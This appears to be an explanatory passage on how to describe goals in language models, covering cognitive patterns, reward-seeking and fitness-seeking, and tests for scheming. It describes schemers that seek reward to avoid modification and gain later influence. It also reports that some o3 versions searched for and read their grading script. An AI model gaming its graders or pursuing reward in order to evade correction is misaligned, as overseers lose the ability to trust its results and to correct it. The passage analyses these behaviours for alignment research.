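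Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models without assuming such goals. A *cognitive pattern*, a term he takes from Mallen and Shlegeris, is a computation inside an AI that influences what it does, often only in certain contexts. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash it detects near the centre of its view. Training can strengthen or weaken each pattern, so an agent might contain many patterns and still look as if it pursued one goal. Betley argues that this language may more closely match what training does, and so be more useful for predicting and aligning models.

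Reward-seeking is more like a goal than writing in capitals is, because it can lead to different actions as the model's beliefs change. But "seeking reward" may cover more than one goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that tries to earn reward over a whole training episode from one that cares about the return on each action. It describes these as two of several similar motivations, and predicts that the boundaries between them will be blurry in real AIs.

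A model might also seek reward for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Only a model with the second motive would be a schemer. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes both, so a high score on their test doesn't show which motive a model has. The two kinds of model could behave differently when graders no longer have any power over them, because a schemer would then have no reason to please the graders. Researchers might create that situation by changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader can still affect it, but not by changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

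Some versions of o3 not only followed a known preference but also searched for and read the script that would grade their work, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. Looking for new information about what earns reward is the kind of flexible behaviour one would expect from a model with a goal. But programmers also routinely read the tests their code has to pass, so a model could have learned to do the same without having reward as a goal.
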